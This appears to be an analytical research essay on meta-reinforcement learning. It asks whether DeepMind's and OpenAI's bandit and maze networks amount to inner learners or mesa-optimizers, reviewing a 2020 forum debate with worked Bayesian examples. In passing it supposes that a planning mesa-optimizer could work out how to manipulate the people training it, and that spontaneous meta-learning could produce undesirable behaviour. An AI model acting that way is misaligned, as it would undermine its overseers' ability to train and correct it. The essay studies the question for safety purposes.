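Only one of the three passages comes from the OpenAI paper. In it, Duan and colleagues wrote that their recurrent agent keeps its internal state between attempts, so that it can learn in its own activations, and that it "also acts as the learning algorithm". The other two passages come from the 2016 DeepMind paper by Wang and colleagues. One describes network dynamics that implement a learning algorithm entirely separate from the one that trained the weights. The other contrasts a model-free system, which stores the values of actions, with a model-based one, which plans by looking ahead. It introduces the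 paper's two-step task, which the OpenAI paper does not include.

Scholl had offered the OpenAI paper as a second group's view, but the mix-up means that two of the three quotations express the view of the group whose work was in dispute. He also took the paper to show that the OpenAI researchers thought they could learn about an algorithm's structure from its behaviour. But Duan and colleagues measured how much reward their networks collected and how long their routes through the mazes were, and did not test whether the network was planning. Wang and colleagues did run such a test, though they suspected that something simpler than planning explained the result.

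Shah did not dispute the remaining point, that experienced machine learning researchers were happy to say their network had learned a learning algorithm. He replied that he objected to people changing their minds a lot because of the result, and that the OpenAI paper reads like an account of how its authors got an approach to work. That is a fair description. The one finding Duan and colleagues called surprising was how far their network outperformed existing methods when it had little time to learn. Shah's reply did not correct the misattribution.

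### Can anything stop it?

Botvinick's claim fails as he stated it, because his three conditions can all hold without producing an inner learner. When Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from a bandit network, the network met all three conditions and still performed at chance. His own group's 2016 paper includes the previous action and reward as inputs in its list of ingredients, but his three conditions omit them. The omission matters for the prediction that inner learners are hard to avoid in AI systems, since programmers decide what a system observes. However, a programmer who wants a capable system has little reason to hide relevant information from it.

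Botvinick's condition of "related tasks" is also too loose. Duan and colleagues argued that the agent has to adapt "as long as different strategies are required for different MDPs" (Markov decision processes, the standard formal description of tasks in RL). A series of bandits in which the right-hand arm is always more likely to give a reward meets Botvinick's condition if the odds vary from 60/40 to 90/10, but a network could solve all of them without adapting, by always choosing that arm.

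A network may also do well by memorising. If it trains on a small, fixed set of tasks and can recognise each one from its first observation, it can store a separate answer for each task in its weights. This will earn full reward in training, but the stored answers won't help on a new task. Louis Kirsch and colleagues studied this in 2022 with transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They generated many tasks by randomly transforming a single image-classification problem. The networks memorised when there were few tasks and learned a general procedure when there were many. The number of tasks needed also depended on the network's size and the details of training, and some networks failed to learn at all.

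More training doesn't always help either. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, where a network could find the right answer either by looking up the label in the examples it had just seen or by memorising the labels in its weights. The ability to use the examples appeared first and then often faded as training went on, while the training error continued to fall. Penalising large weights seemed to make the ability last longer.

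These were supervised experiments, so they count against Botvinick's claim only by analogy. They also suggest why the DeepMind simulations avoided the same problem. In the bandits, the program drew new payout probabilities for every episode, so the network could not have stored the answers in its weights. A network might well have memorised the 1,000 training pictures in Harlow's task, but that would not have helped it choose between them, because a picture that was right in one episode could be wrong in the next. Duan and colleagues ran a greater risk of memorisation because they trained on a fixed set of 1,000 mazes. On 1,000 new mazes of the same size, their best network took no longer on the second attempt than on the first in 91.7% of cases, and its average successful route shortened from 52 steps to 39, so the training set was evidently large enough to get past pure memorising. On larger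 mazes, the proportion of cases in which the second attempt took no longer than the first dropped to 71.4%.

Even with all the ingredients in place, some training runs fail. On Harlow's task in the 2016 paper, 26% of networks with a single LSTM reached top performance under the best settings the researchers found, compared with 43% of networks with two stacked LSTMs. Networks of the same design differed only in their random seeds. Duan and colleagues reported that performance on the mazes varied greatly with the initial weights, and that even on small mazes the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and explored again.

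In a bandit experiment with 50 arms and 500 choices, Duan and colleagues' network earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for the Gittins method and 250 for random choice. To test whether the network was too small or too simple to do better, they trained the same type of network by supervised learning to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it reached the Gittins level. So weights that performed that well existed, but the outer learner had not found them. With 10 choices, the network trained by reinforcement learning did at least as well as the Gittins method.

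These results count against Botvinick's claim that "you can't stop it" as a guarantee about any one run, but the claim is more defensible as a description of what training pushes towards. The network trained on the 50-armed bandit had plainly learned to adapt, though not as well as it could have. The failed runs on Harlow's task may reflect how hard it was to train on pixels with the methods of 2016, and a stronger outer learner might have succeeded. These shortfalls are not very reassuring for someone worried about unintended inner learners, because developers work hard to make their training methods succeed more often.

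### Does the memory have to be recurrent?

The DeepMind networks kept their memory in a recurrent state, which a transformer lacks. For each output, a transformer rereads the recorded history, up to some maximum length, and works out what it needs. GPT-3 is a transformer, so the contributors to Demski's thread wanted to know whether rereading the history counted as memory.

Gwern Branwen argued that it makes no fundamental difference whether a network keeps a recurrent state or reads the full history. A recurrent network computes its state from the history, usually losing some information, and a big enough network that can read the full history can compute the same thing. He compared a transformer that sees only one token (a word or piece of a word) to a recurrent network without its hidden state. Neither could learn within a task, because neither would have access to what had happened so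 far.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that this is true for agents with unlimited computing power, but not for realistic ones. Her counterexample is a game that uses a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Player A secretly writes down a string of bits $x$. Player B announces a value $y$, then a string $z$. If $y$ is not equal to $f(z)$, player A gets the full reward. Otherwise, A's reward is the fraction of bits that match between $x$ and $z$.

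Player B should pick a random $z$, compute $y = f(z)$, and announce $y$ and then $z$. A recurrent network can do this because it can hold $z$ in its internal state while it announces $y$. A transformer has access only to the history, which contains $y$ but not $z$ after the first announcement. To announce $z$, it would have to recover it from $y$, which is infeasible because $f$ is one-way.

Kosoy then found a way around her own objection. If player B's random bits are part of the input, they become part of the history, and the transformer can recompute $z$ from them whenever it needs to. The same trick would let a transformer simulate any recurrent network that uses randomness. Branwen still objected that recurrent networks are usually deterministic anyway, and Kosoy answered that she had already conceded that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this sense.

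The exchange settles what each design can do in principle, provided that the transformer is large enough and its history long enough. It means that Botvinick's memory condition should refer to access to what has happened so far in the task, and that nothing depends on storing it in a recurrent state. It leaves open how easily training finds the procedure in either design. A recurrent network has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter, and its state has a fixed size, so it cannot retain an arbitrarily long list of facts. A transformer can go back and look for a fact when it turns out to need it. Another commenter thought that the important practical difference was control, since a recurrent network determines what goes into its memory, while GPT-3 does not determine its history. (It does so in part, because the words that it produces become part of the text it reads next.)

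Later experiments found that the choice of architecture can matter a good deal. *In-Context Language Learning* reports that transformers did significantly better than recurrent and convolutional networks at learning an unfamiliar artificial language from examples in their input, even where the architectures performed about equally well on other problems. All these networks had some access to the earlier examples, which is all Botvinick's condition requires, but the recurrent ones learned less from them than the transformers did.

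## Could the result have been predicted from reinforcement learning theory?

Shah thought so, on the strength of two premises. The best policy in these tasks has to keep track of past rewards and base its choices on them. And when researchers apply an RL algorithm to a problem, nobody should be surprised if it finds a policy close to the best one. Together the premises predict a network that tries both arms and then stays with the one that pays, which is what Wang and colleagues observed. Both, he told Scholl, require only basic knowledge of RL. (He also concluded that nobody should have changed their mind because of the paper, but that depends on what people believed beforehand.)

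In his first comment, Shah compared the bandit player to a program playing the video game Pong, which looks at where the ball is to decide how to move. Both policies respond to what they observe, but the Pong program can see the ball when it needs to, while the bandit player has to combine a series of wins and losses that it can no longer see. Wichers had already made a related point under Scholl's post. He wrote that any agent trained in a world it sees only partly has to act to find out about the rest, and that the previous reward is just another observation for the policy.

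Shah's first comment also shows that the theory rules out some results. He had only skimmed the paper, but he took Demski to be claiming that performance continues to improve after the weights are frozen, and he was fairly confident that this was false. He seems to have thought Demski meant lasting improvement. If so, he was right to reject the claim, because the network's memory resets between bandits. Shah later agreed with Scholl that the learning within an episode happens in the activations.

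### What the player cannot see

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees everything relevant to what happens next, so it can ignore the past. In a partially observable one (a POMDP), some of this information is hidden. In a bandit problem, the agent can't see the payout probabilities that the program drew at the start of the episode.

Call the bandit $M$ and the family it comes from $\rho$. Before the first pull, the agent can know at most how often each bandit turns up in the family. After $t$ pulls, with actions $a_k$ and rewards $r_k$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

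$$P(M \mid a_{1:t}, r_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \rho(M)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(r_k \mid M, a_k).$$

According to a standard result in POMDP theory, an optimal policy needs only these probabilities and the number of pulls left. With two independent arms, it can calculate the probabilities from four numbers, the counts of wins and losses on each arm, because the order of the wins and losses doesn't matter. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. A network that plays close to optimally must have access to equivalent information, whether it stores a running summary or rereads the full history.

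The same reasoning explains some findings that Shah did not mention. When the reward is removed from the network's inputs, the history contains only the network's own choices, which carry no information about the bandit. The probabilities then never move from their starting values, so no policy can beat chance, and the network did not beat it either. When the arms are linked, each pull gives information about both, so the best policy settles on one sooner, as the network did. A network trained on linked arms has in effect learned the wrong $\rho$ for independent arms, and it did worse on them.

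### A bandit with four pulls

A small example shows how much memory helps. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$, and arm B does so with probability $1-p$. A program draws $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode, and the player gets four pulls.

Arm A wins with probability $p$ and arm B with probability $1-p$, so a win on A is as likely as a loss on B, and a loss on A is as likely as a win on B. Each pull therefore gives the same information about $p$, whichever arm the player chooses. The player has no reason to explore, and the best policy always pulls the arm that currently looks better.

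A player with no memory, who sees neither past choices nor past rewards, can only pull A with some fixed probability $q$. The average of $p$ is 1/2, so each pull earns

$$q\cdot\tfrac12 + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is, and four pulls earn 2.0.

A player who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats a choice that paid and switches after one that didn't, which amounts to pulling the arm that the last toss named. This earns a reward when two tosses in a row agree, and the average chance of that is

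$$\int_0^1 \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] dp = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac23.$$

The first pull is a guess, so the total is $\tfrac12 + 3\cdot\tfrac23 = 2.5$.

The Bayes-optimal player uses every toss. If $a$ of the first $n$ tosses came up "A", Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value of $p$ proportional to $p^a(1-p)^{n-a}$, and the expected value of $p$ is $(a+1)/(n+2)$. The player pulls the arm with the higher count. Because $p$ is uniform, every value of $a$ from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so the expected reward on pull $n+1$ is

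$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{a=0}^{n}\frac{\max(a,\,n-a)+1}{n+2}.$$

This gives 1/2 for the first pull and 2/3 for the second. The third earns $\tfrac13\left(\tfrac34+\tfrac24+\tfrac34\right) = \tfrac23$, and the fourth $\tfrac14\left(\tfrac45+\tfrac35+\tfrac35+\tfrac45\right) = \tfrac{7}{10}$.

| Player | Pull 1 | Pull 2 | Pull 3 | Pull 4 | Total over 4 pulls | Total over 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
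| No memory | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.5 | 66.5 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/10 | 2.53 | 73.8 |
| Told $p$ in advance | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3.0 | 75 |

Shah's first premise holds here, since a player without memory does no better than chance. But over four pulls, remembering only the last result earns nearly as much as remembering them all. Win-stay does worse only on the fourth pull, when the first two tosses agree and the third contradicts them. This happens in one episode in six and lowers the expected reward by 1/5, for an average loss of 1/30 on that pull. The gap widens over longer runs. Win-stay never averages more than 2/3 per pull because it uses only the last toss, while the optimal player approaches 3/4, the average of the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

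Even a feedforward network with frozen weights could follow the win-stay rule, because the rule uses only the previous action and reward, and Wang and colleagues supplied both as inputs.

### A rule of thumb or Bayesian inference?

Wichers had suggested a hypothetical rule of this kind. It would, 90% of the time, pick the image that led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise pick an image at random. He argued that because such a simple rule could solve the task, good performance doesn't show that the network evaluates possible actions against a goal.

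He seems to have had Harlow's task with pictures in mind, and his point is strong for that task. Feedback on the first trial reveals which of the two pictures is right, so win-stay, lose-shift is the best possible policy from the second trial on. That rule and ideal Bayesian reasoning lead to the same choices, so the network's nearly perfect choices fit both equally well.

In the linked bandit above, a rule that uses only the last ten results can earn at most about 0.73 per pull, and choosing at random a tenth of the time lowers this to about 0.70. Over 100 pulls, Wichers's rule would therefore earn no more than about 70, against 73.8 for the optimal player. A player who goes by the last result improves only between the first and second pulls and keeps switching after every loss. The DeepMind network instead built up its preference over many trials, took longer to do so when the odds were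 close, and had lower regret on independent arms than Thompson sampling.

Branwen replied to Wichers that researchers in this area usually claim their networks do more than "play the winner", which would need only one neuron to keep track of the winning arm. They claim that the networks perform amortized Bayesian inference, meaning that most of the computation is done during training, so the trained network needs little computation to produce the answer at each step. Branwen quoted Duff, who in 2002 described "an offline computation of an online, adaptive machine" and compared the process to compiling a program and loading it into an agent.

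The paper first on his reading list explains why training should have this effect. Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, started with prediction, where the mathematics is simplest. A program draws a hidden task $M$, generates a sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from it, and penalises the network by $-\log \pi_t(x_t)$, where $\pi_t(x_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to what came next. Then it draws another task. The network never sees $M$. Given what it has seen so far, the next observation will on average have the probability

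$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t}).$$

The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these. A network that reaches this minimum therefore makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian reasoner who started with the right $\rho$, although no programmer wrote Bayes' rule into it and its weights no longer change. To do this, it must keep a sufficient statistic in its memory.

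Ortega and colleagues tried this on coins of unknown bias. They trained a network of 20 LSTM units on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. The ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, and gives heads a probability of $(\text{heads}+1)/(\text{tosses}+2)$, the same formula as in the four-pull bandit. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should therefore lead to the same memory state, so the possible states form a lattice. A two-dimensional plot of the trained network's activity showed a very similar lattice, though the researchers judged the match by eye and the task was very short. They also noted that training does not force the network to find the most compact summary, that different starting weights can produce different internal layouts, and that there is no guarantee for sequences longer than those in training.

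The linked bandit is this coin problem with a choice added, so its optimal policy is also simple. It can keep a tally, adding one when the evidence favours A and subtracting one when it favours B, and choose an arm by the tally's sign. After 99 pulls the evidence could have arrived in $2^{99}$ different orders, but there are only 100 possible tallies. Because the Bayes-optimal policy on this task is itself a simple rule, Wichers could be right that a simple rule explains the behaviour, and Branwen could also be right that the network does more than play the winner. With independent arms, the policy needs four counts and a way to decide when a less promising arm is worth trying, which is harder to reduce to a rule of thumb.

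Branwen's description of the DeepMind networks rested more on theory than on measurement. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on reward, and Ortega and colleagues treat that case separately. In prediction, the data reveal the right answer after each step. In decision-making nobody knows the best action, so training has to improve the policy and absorb the statistics of the tasks together, and they called this far more challenging than training a network to imitate Thompson sampling from expert demonstrations. Their theoretical account assumes that the policy has already converged. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) dates the first targeted comparison between meta-learned predictors and Bayes-optimal ones to 2020, two years after the DeepMind paper. The bandit network's regret was also higher than that of the optimal Gittins method, so "approximately Bayesian"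 is the most that its behaviour supports. (Whether it holds anything like beliefs internally is a matter for studies of its activations.)

Ortega and colleagues also predicted that an inner learner could appear without a designed series of tasks. Imagine an agent with a finite number of memory states that receives one endless stream of data. It must return to at least one of those states repeatedly. Each return works like a memory reset, the stretch until the next return works like an episode, and the condition of the data source at that moment works like a hidden task. Training on a long enough window of the stream therefore amounts to training on many tasks that nobody designed. They called this spontaneous meta-learning, and warned that developers cannot easily control what the agent learns and that it could produce undesirable behaviour. The argument comes closer to Botvinick's "You can't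 stop it" than anything in Shah's comments does. It shows that the conditions for meta-learning can arise by themselves, but not that each stretch of data contains enough to make adapting worthwhile.

### Why couldn't the outer learner do the adapting?

Shah's premises imply that something has to adapt to each new bandit, but not that an inner learner does it, because the outer learner also responds to rewards and could in principle adapt by changing the weights. In his post, Demski suggested two possible reasons why an inner learner would adapt instead. Rewards might come so rarely that the outer learner learns slowly, in which case an inner learner with its own, more frequent reward signal would speed things up. He thought it more likely that the outer learning rate was too slow or too inflexible for the situation.

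Hubinger proposed timing as a third reason. The outer learner changes the weights after the agent has taken its actions, while the network can adapt during the episode. If good actions require learning within the episode, the network has to do that learning itself.

Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization with Hubinger, objected that an RL algorithm can update the weights after every observation. He suspected that a recurrent network trained on bandits in this way would still learn to learn. Hubinger answered that even then, the algorithm gets no new information until the agent has acted. More formally, he argued that if every reasonably efficient program that comes close to the best policy must perform some operation $f$, then a network that comes close must perform $f$ too, because gradient descent cannot run $f$ on the current situation and put the answer into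 the weights before the network acts.

Mikulik accepted this but couldn't see how it applied to learning, which to him meant a change that lasts. A lasting change affects the next step at the earliest, and by then the outer learner could already have made the same change. Hubinger gave the example of a language model, which has to work out from a prompt what the writer is trying to do before it can continue the text. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, but pointed out that a task can require such learning without requiring an inner RL algorithm.

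Mikulik's argument was stronger for bandits. The result of pull 1 is available before pull 2, so an outer learner that updated after every pull would receive the evidence in time to use it on the next one. Hubinger's argument is sound when a lot of information arrives at once and the network must use it immediately, as with a prompt. It also describes what happened at DeepMind, where Wang and colleagues traced outcomes back through windows of at least 100 steps, so an episode of 100 pulls was normally over before the weights changed.

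Mikulik argued that gradient updates are a poor way to track what happens within an episode. The optimal player needs to move from one value of the sufficient statistic to the next, and small changes to the weights may not get it there. A recurrent network can instead update its activations in any way that proved useful in training.

The linked bandit supports him. Suppose a policy without memory has a single weight $w$, pulls A with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and updates $w$ after every pull by the basic rule from the start of this report, with an estimated reward of 1/2 and a step size of $\eta$. A pull of A changes the weight by $\eta\,(r-\tfrac12)(1-\sigma(w))$, and a pull of B changes it by $-\eta\,(r-\tfrac12)\,\sigma(w)$. Every update goes in the right direction, but the sizes are wrong. If the policy pulls A 90% of the time, a loss on A moves the weight towards B by $0.05\eta$,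 while a win on B moves it by $0.45\eta$. These two results are the same evidence about $p$, but the rule counts the win on B nine times as heavily. Raising $\eta$ would not help, because it scales both steps equally. An LSTM can add the same amount to its cell state each time.

A programmer could design a network whose weights keep a fair tally under gradient updates. Mikulik noted that MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which trains the starting weights so that a few gradient steps suffice for a new task, would presumably produce such weights if applied to bandits. He thought this would be an easy experiment to run.

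### Does reinforcement learning find the best policy?

A commenter called Pongo was confused by the claim in Shah's second premise that RL algorithms tend to find policies close to the best one. Pongo asked whether these algorithms didn't have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some solutions more readily than others.

Shah replied that they do, and that this was one of the caveats he had mentioned without listing. An algorithm that keeps a separate table entry for each situation can find the best policy if it explores without limit. With less exploration, the outcome depends on the environment and its rewards. With neural networks, even unlimited exploration doesn't guarantee the best policy, because training can get stuck in an inferior solution and the network may be unable to represent the best one. He added that RL algorithms often fail in practice, and that researchers use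 many tricks and a lot of tuning to get them to work.

He suggested a better version of the premise, which was that if a paper reports results with RL, the policy is probably good, because otherwise the researchers wouldn't have published it. He still recommended assuming as a first approximation that training finds the best policy, then looking for reasons it might not, such as rewards too rare for the agent to learn from. He wrote that someone who had expected RL to fail on these bandits could reasonably be impressed that it didn't, but that this would be an odd expectation for a simple task with almost unlimited data.

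The revised premise is more accurate, but it changes the argument's prediction from what happens when someone trains a network to what happens in published papers. The revised premise could be true no matter how many failures went unpublished.

Assuming that training finds the best policy works well for simple bandits. But most of DeepMind's networks never mastered Harlow's task, and on OpenAI's 50-armed bandit, RL training produced a worse policy than the same type of network could represent. A researcher relying only on that assumption would have predicted what the successful networks did, but not how many networks would fail.

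Ortega and colleagues are equally careful about the corresponding step in their theory, calling it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum. Whether training comes close depends on the network's biases and memory, the training algorithm, and the tasks, some of which allow much more compression than others. In a coin or bandit problem, a huge number of histories reduce to a few counts. If no two histories are interchangeable, the network has to learn a separate response to each, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

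Inductive bias also matters when several policies perform almost equally well. In the four-pull bandit, win-stay, lose-shift earns 98.7% of the optimal total, so reward only slightly favors the optimal policy, and a network could settle on either and count as near-optimal. Over 100 pulls, win-stay earns about 90%, so reward favors the optimal policy more strongly. Shah's premises therefore predict that the network will adapt, and they predict more about how it adapts as episodes get longer. They don't predict what computation inside the network produces the choices, and Shah didn't claim that they did.

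### If it was predictable, why did the researchers call it new?

Scholl's best counterargument was that researchers with a record in machine learning had presented the result as a discovery. In his first long comment, Shah had guessed that they might not be very familiar with AI. After seeing their publications, he dropped this guess and said he had a few other hypotheses, none particularly likely. He agreed that their attitude was evidence against his claim that the result would be obvious to RL researchers. He also noted that the 2018 paper was addressed to neuroscientists, who might well have been surprised by it.

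The researchers' earlier work helps explain their attitude. They had expected the basic effect in 2016, and their newer claim in 2018 was an account of dopamine and the prefrontal cortex, which no theorem about POMDPs implies. POMDP theory describes what a good player would do in each simulated task, but it doesn't show that monkeys and rats arrive at that behavior by the same process.

This explanation doesn't cover Botvinick's interview, where "out of thin air" referred to the basic effect.

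A result can also follow easily from a theory without being obvious to people who know the theory. When another commenter asked Shah what to read, he wrote that a handyman giving advice on house repairs might not think to mention which way to turn a screw. Similarly, before this debate he would not have thought to tell anyone to work out the best policy and then expect RL to find something similar. Someone without that habit could know the definition of a POMDP, have published in machine learning, and still find it striking that a network with frozen weights gets better at a bandit. Scholl's evidence therefore weakens the claim that the result was obvious much more than the claim that it was predictable, which rests on an argument anyone can check.

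## What would a network have to do to count as a mesa-optimizer?

Even if theory predicts that a network trained on bandits will adapt to each new one, whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition, and people in the August 2020 debate used different ones. Shah said he didn't understand what others meant by the "likelihood" of mesa-optimization. If they meant the chance that a network's weights come to encode a search algorithm, he thought the DeepMind paper provided roughly zero evidence. If they meant the chance that a policy trained by RL will learn without gradient descent, he couldn't imagine an intelligent system for which that was false.

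Other contributors had further meanings in mind. Four requirements came up, and familiar systems meet different ones:

| System | Searches internally, with an explicit objective | Improves with frozen weights | Steers toward an outcome | Acquires abilities that training did not supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | No | Yes | No |
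| DeepMind's bandit network | Not shown | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |
| GPT-3 | Not shown | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |

(Thermostats and most chess programs could not be mesa-optimizers anyway, because people design them and no training process produces them.)

### Search with an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal structure, so good behaviour alone can't show that a system is one. Their example of a network that qualifies is TreeQN, an agent that predicts where several possible sequences of actions would lead and uses the predictions to estimate how good each action is. Its designers built in this look-ahead, but Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary agent with a flexible enough network might learn something similar.

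To do this on a bandit, the DeepMind network would have to represent the left and right arms as options, attach an expected reward to each, and choose by comparing them. A network that keeps the simple tally from the linked bandit does none of this, and it doesn't have to represent reward as a goal. Since both networks could make identical choices on every trial, the bandit results can't show which kind DeepMind had trained. Hubinger and colleagues had already written that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer, because researchers could not see well into neural networks and had no general, precise definition of "optimizer".

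The 2019 definition also sets no minimum amount of search. In a 2022 exchange with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, Shah found it plausible that a powerful model would consider ten plans, or even a million, and pick the best. But he thought most of the work would be in coming up with good plans. He also described two kinds of system that search. The first consists of a single search, which always looks for the plan that scores highest on one built-in goal. The second uses search as a tool, applying it to whatever subgoal it has just set itself. Shah did not count the second kind as a mesa-optimizer, because he couldn't see what its mesa-objective would be. Wentworth expected trained systems to look roughly like the second kind.

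Humans may not meet the definition either. A post that Shah had summarised for his newsletter argued that they fail it, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function that they try to maximise. Hubinger and colleagues had treated humans as a clear example, with evolution as the base optimizer and the brain as the mesa-optimizer. The post also pointed out that a small network with no search at all can learn to go to the nearest key in a simple game of chests and keys, so it behaves as if it were maximising keys. It recommended the term "malign generalization" instead, for any case in which a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't. Shah strongly agreed, though he noted that the post had come out of a conversation with him. In August 2020 he wrote that he had never understood why the forum tied mesa-optimization to search.

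### Learning with frozen weights

Some of Scholl's readers concluded that the DeepMind network was a mesa-optimizer simply because it still learned after its weights were frozen. It qualifies if that kind of learning is enough.

But this requirement leaves out the objective, which was the reason for worrying about mesa-optimizers. A network that only keeps a tally can do badly in a new situation, but it has no mesa-objective that could differ from the training objective. The requirement is also hard to limit, because if using a memory is enough, a network that counts its own moves might qualify too.

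Mikulik asked the others to stop saying "learning", or to use it only in its standard machine learning sense of changing the weights. He expected advanced agents to respond to their observations in very sophisticated ways, but not necessarily in the way an RL algorithm does. Hubinger answered that he had used "learning" vaguely on purpose, since his argument about timing didn't depend on how the network responded to its observations.

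### Selection and control

Demski had argued in 2019 that "optimizer" covers both selection and control. He wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the work on mesa-optimizers, which defined optimizers to include only selection.

Demski used "selection" for a process that can try any candidate, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only by its final choice. His example was simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate solution and checks how good the result is. A controller gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single route, using its sensors to correct its course, and each correction affects which routes remain open. One can measure how well a selection process works by comparing its output with a random candidate, but for a controller one has to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

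Demski described a range of cases. A bottle cap has no sensors and does one job in a predictable way. A thermostat senses a difference from a target temperature and corrects it. A plant does complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no apparent internal target. A guided missile may track its target's position, but if it calculates its course from a formula, it has no goal in the 2019 sense. A chess program is also a controller, since every move counts, but it chooses its moves by search, so it meets the 2019 definition. Demski thought systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program in this range.

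Abram Demski treated the bandit problem as a borderline case between selection and control. It resembles selection because the player's earlier choices don't change how good each arm is. He still called it a control problem, because the player receives the result of every pull and so can't try an arm without it counting. The DeepMind network is therefore a controller in his sense, whatever happens inside it, since he judged controllers from the outside by how well they steer.

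In his August 2020 post, Demski used this distinction to interpret Wichers's doubt. He took Wichers to mean that there was no evidence of search, and that the inner process might be more like a thermostat, using simple heuristics to move toward a goal. Demski called such systems mesa-controllers. They seemed less worrying than mesa-searchers because they don't plan with a model of the world, and so wouldn't work out how to manipulate the people training them. But he thought the DeepMind result was a significant reason not to dismiss them, because an RL algorithm can adapt to new situations and behave in novel, clever ways that a thermostat-like set of heuristics can't.

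One commenter replied that most RL training algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model, and that Demski was underestimating "deep thermostats". The learning rule that DeepMind fitted to the network's choices in the volatility simulation is a feedback loop like a thermostat's, because it measures the gap between an estimate and a result and closes part of it. So being an RL algorithm doesn't put a process in a different class from controllers, and a controller with a rich model behind it can do a great deal.

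The line between searching and not searching is also unclear because a circuit might store the results of a search instead of running it. Hubinger and colleagues had speculated that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Demski expected such a circuit to store something like search results, and he considered it exactly as concerning as an agent that did search, since it would follow the same policy. A commenter objected that a circuit can simulate a search without being much larger than the number of steps the search takes, so the smallest circuit might well run the search. Demski then worked out that, roughly, a circuit that runs the search is as large as a table of all the answers when the search takes exponentially many steps in the size of the input. The table is smaller if the search is slower than that, and larger if it is faster.

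Search doesn't guarantee control either. Another commenter pointed out that a system may search for the best plan within its own model of the world but may achieve nothing in the real world if that model is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues had admitted in a footnote that they were assuming search makes a system's objective coherent, and that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

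The broadest view is that search is nearly everywhere. Scholl jokingly called it "search panpsychism", after the philosophical doctrine that mind is everywhere. One way to make the view precise is to measure optimization power in bits, as Hubinger and colleagues did, by counting how many times an optimizer halves the space of possibilities. A network that is at first equally likely to choose either of two arms and ends up always choosing one has halved its options once, whether it compared the arms or kept a tally. On this view the DeepMind network certainly searches, but so does a thermostat when it selects "on" instead of "off", so counting the network as a searcher would tell safety researchers very little about it.

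### When does a forecaster become a learner?

Demski reserved the name mesa-learner for a system that has acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm, as opposed to one that has merely become a very good conditional model, whose predictions depend in the right way on what it has seen. He used an example about the weather to show how gradually one turns into the other.

Suppose the weather is usually sunny and rain always lasts exactly two days. A system trained on this weather will learn that a second rainy day follows the first. Nobody would call that learning to learn. Now suppose rain can last longer and each kind of weather tends to persist. After seeing one rainy day, the trained system expects rain tomorrow, so its forecasts for rainy spells improve after a single example. Finally, suppose a rainy spell becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. The system's forecasts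 for rainy spells now keep improving as it sees more rainy days, even though its weights are frozen, much as the DeepMind network's choices improved from pull to pull.

In the final example, the rules themselves change over time. Sun and rain alternate for a while, later each day's weather is independent of the last, and later still two rainy days and a sunny one repeat. A system that forecasts this well has to adapt to many different situations, so it starts to look like a general-purpose learning algorithm. But each step only made it a better model of the weather, and Demski saw no need to suppose that it contained a second model or a new agent. He thought that at some level of sophistication, a general method of adapting might be easier to learn than every specific pattern, and that the system might then count as a mesa-optimizer.

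A variation on his example shows that forecasts alone can't settle the question. Suppose that each season has a hidden chance of rain $p$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that it rains each day with that chance. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the best forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, as in the coin problem. It seems natural to say that the forecaster is learning $p$. In a different world there is no hidden $p$, and a fixed law makes the chance of rain tomorrow equal to $(r+1)/(n+2)$. A forecaster who knows the law has nothing left to learn. Yet both worlds produce every sequence of weather with the same probability. For rain, rain, sun, rain, the hidden-chance world gives

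$$\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp = \tfrac{1}{20},$$

and the fixed-law world gives

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac35 = \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The same program is the best forecaster in both worlds. We can describe it as learning or as applying a rule, and its forecasts give no reason to prefer either description.

Researchers can still test how general an algorithm is by giving it other kinds of task. Branwen argued in the comments on Demski's post that every algorithm trades generality for efficiency, and that meta-learning works because the inner algorithm is much more specialised than the outer one. His example was Dactyl, OpenAI's system for handling a cube with a robot hand. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, trained a recurrent network to adapt to many possible robot hands in very few tries. Branwen guessed that the network adapted several orders of magnitude faster than PPO would by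 training a network directly. But the network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, where PPO would still work.

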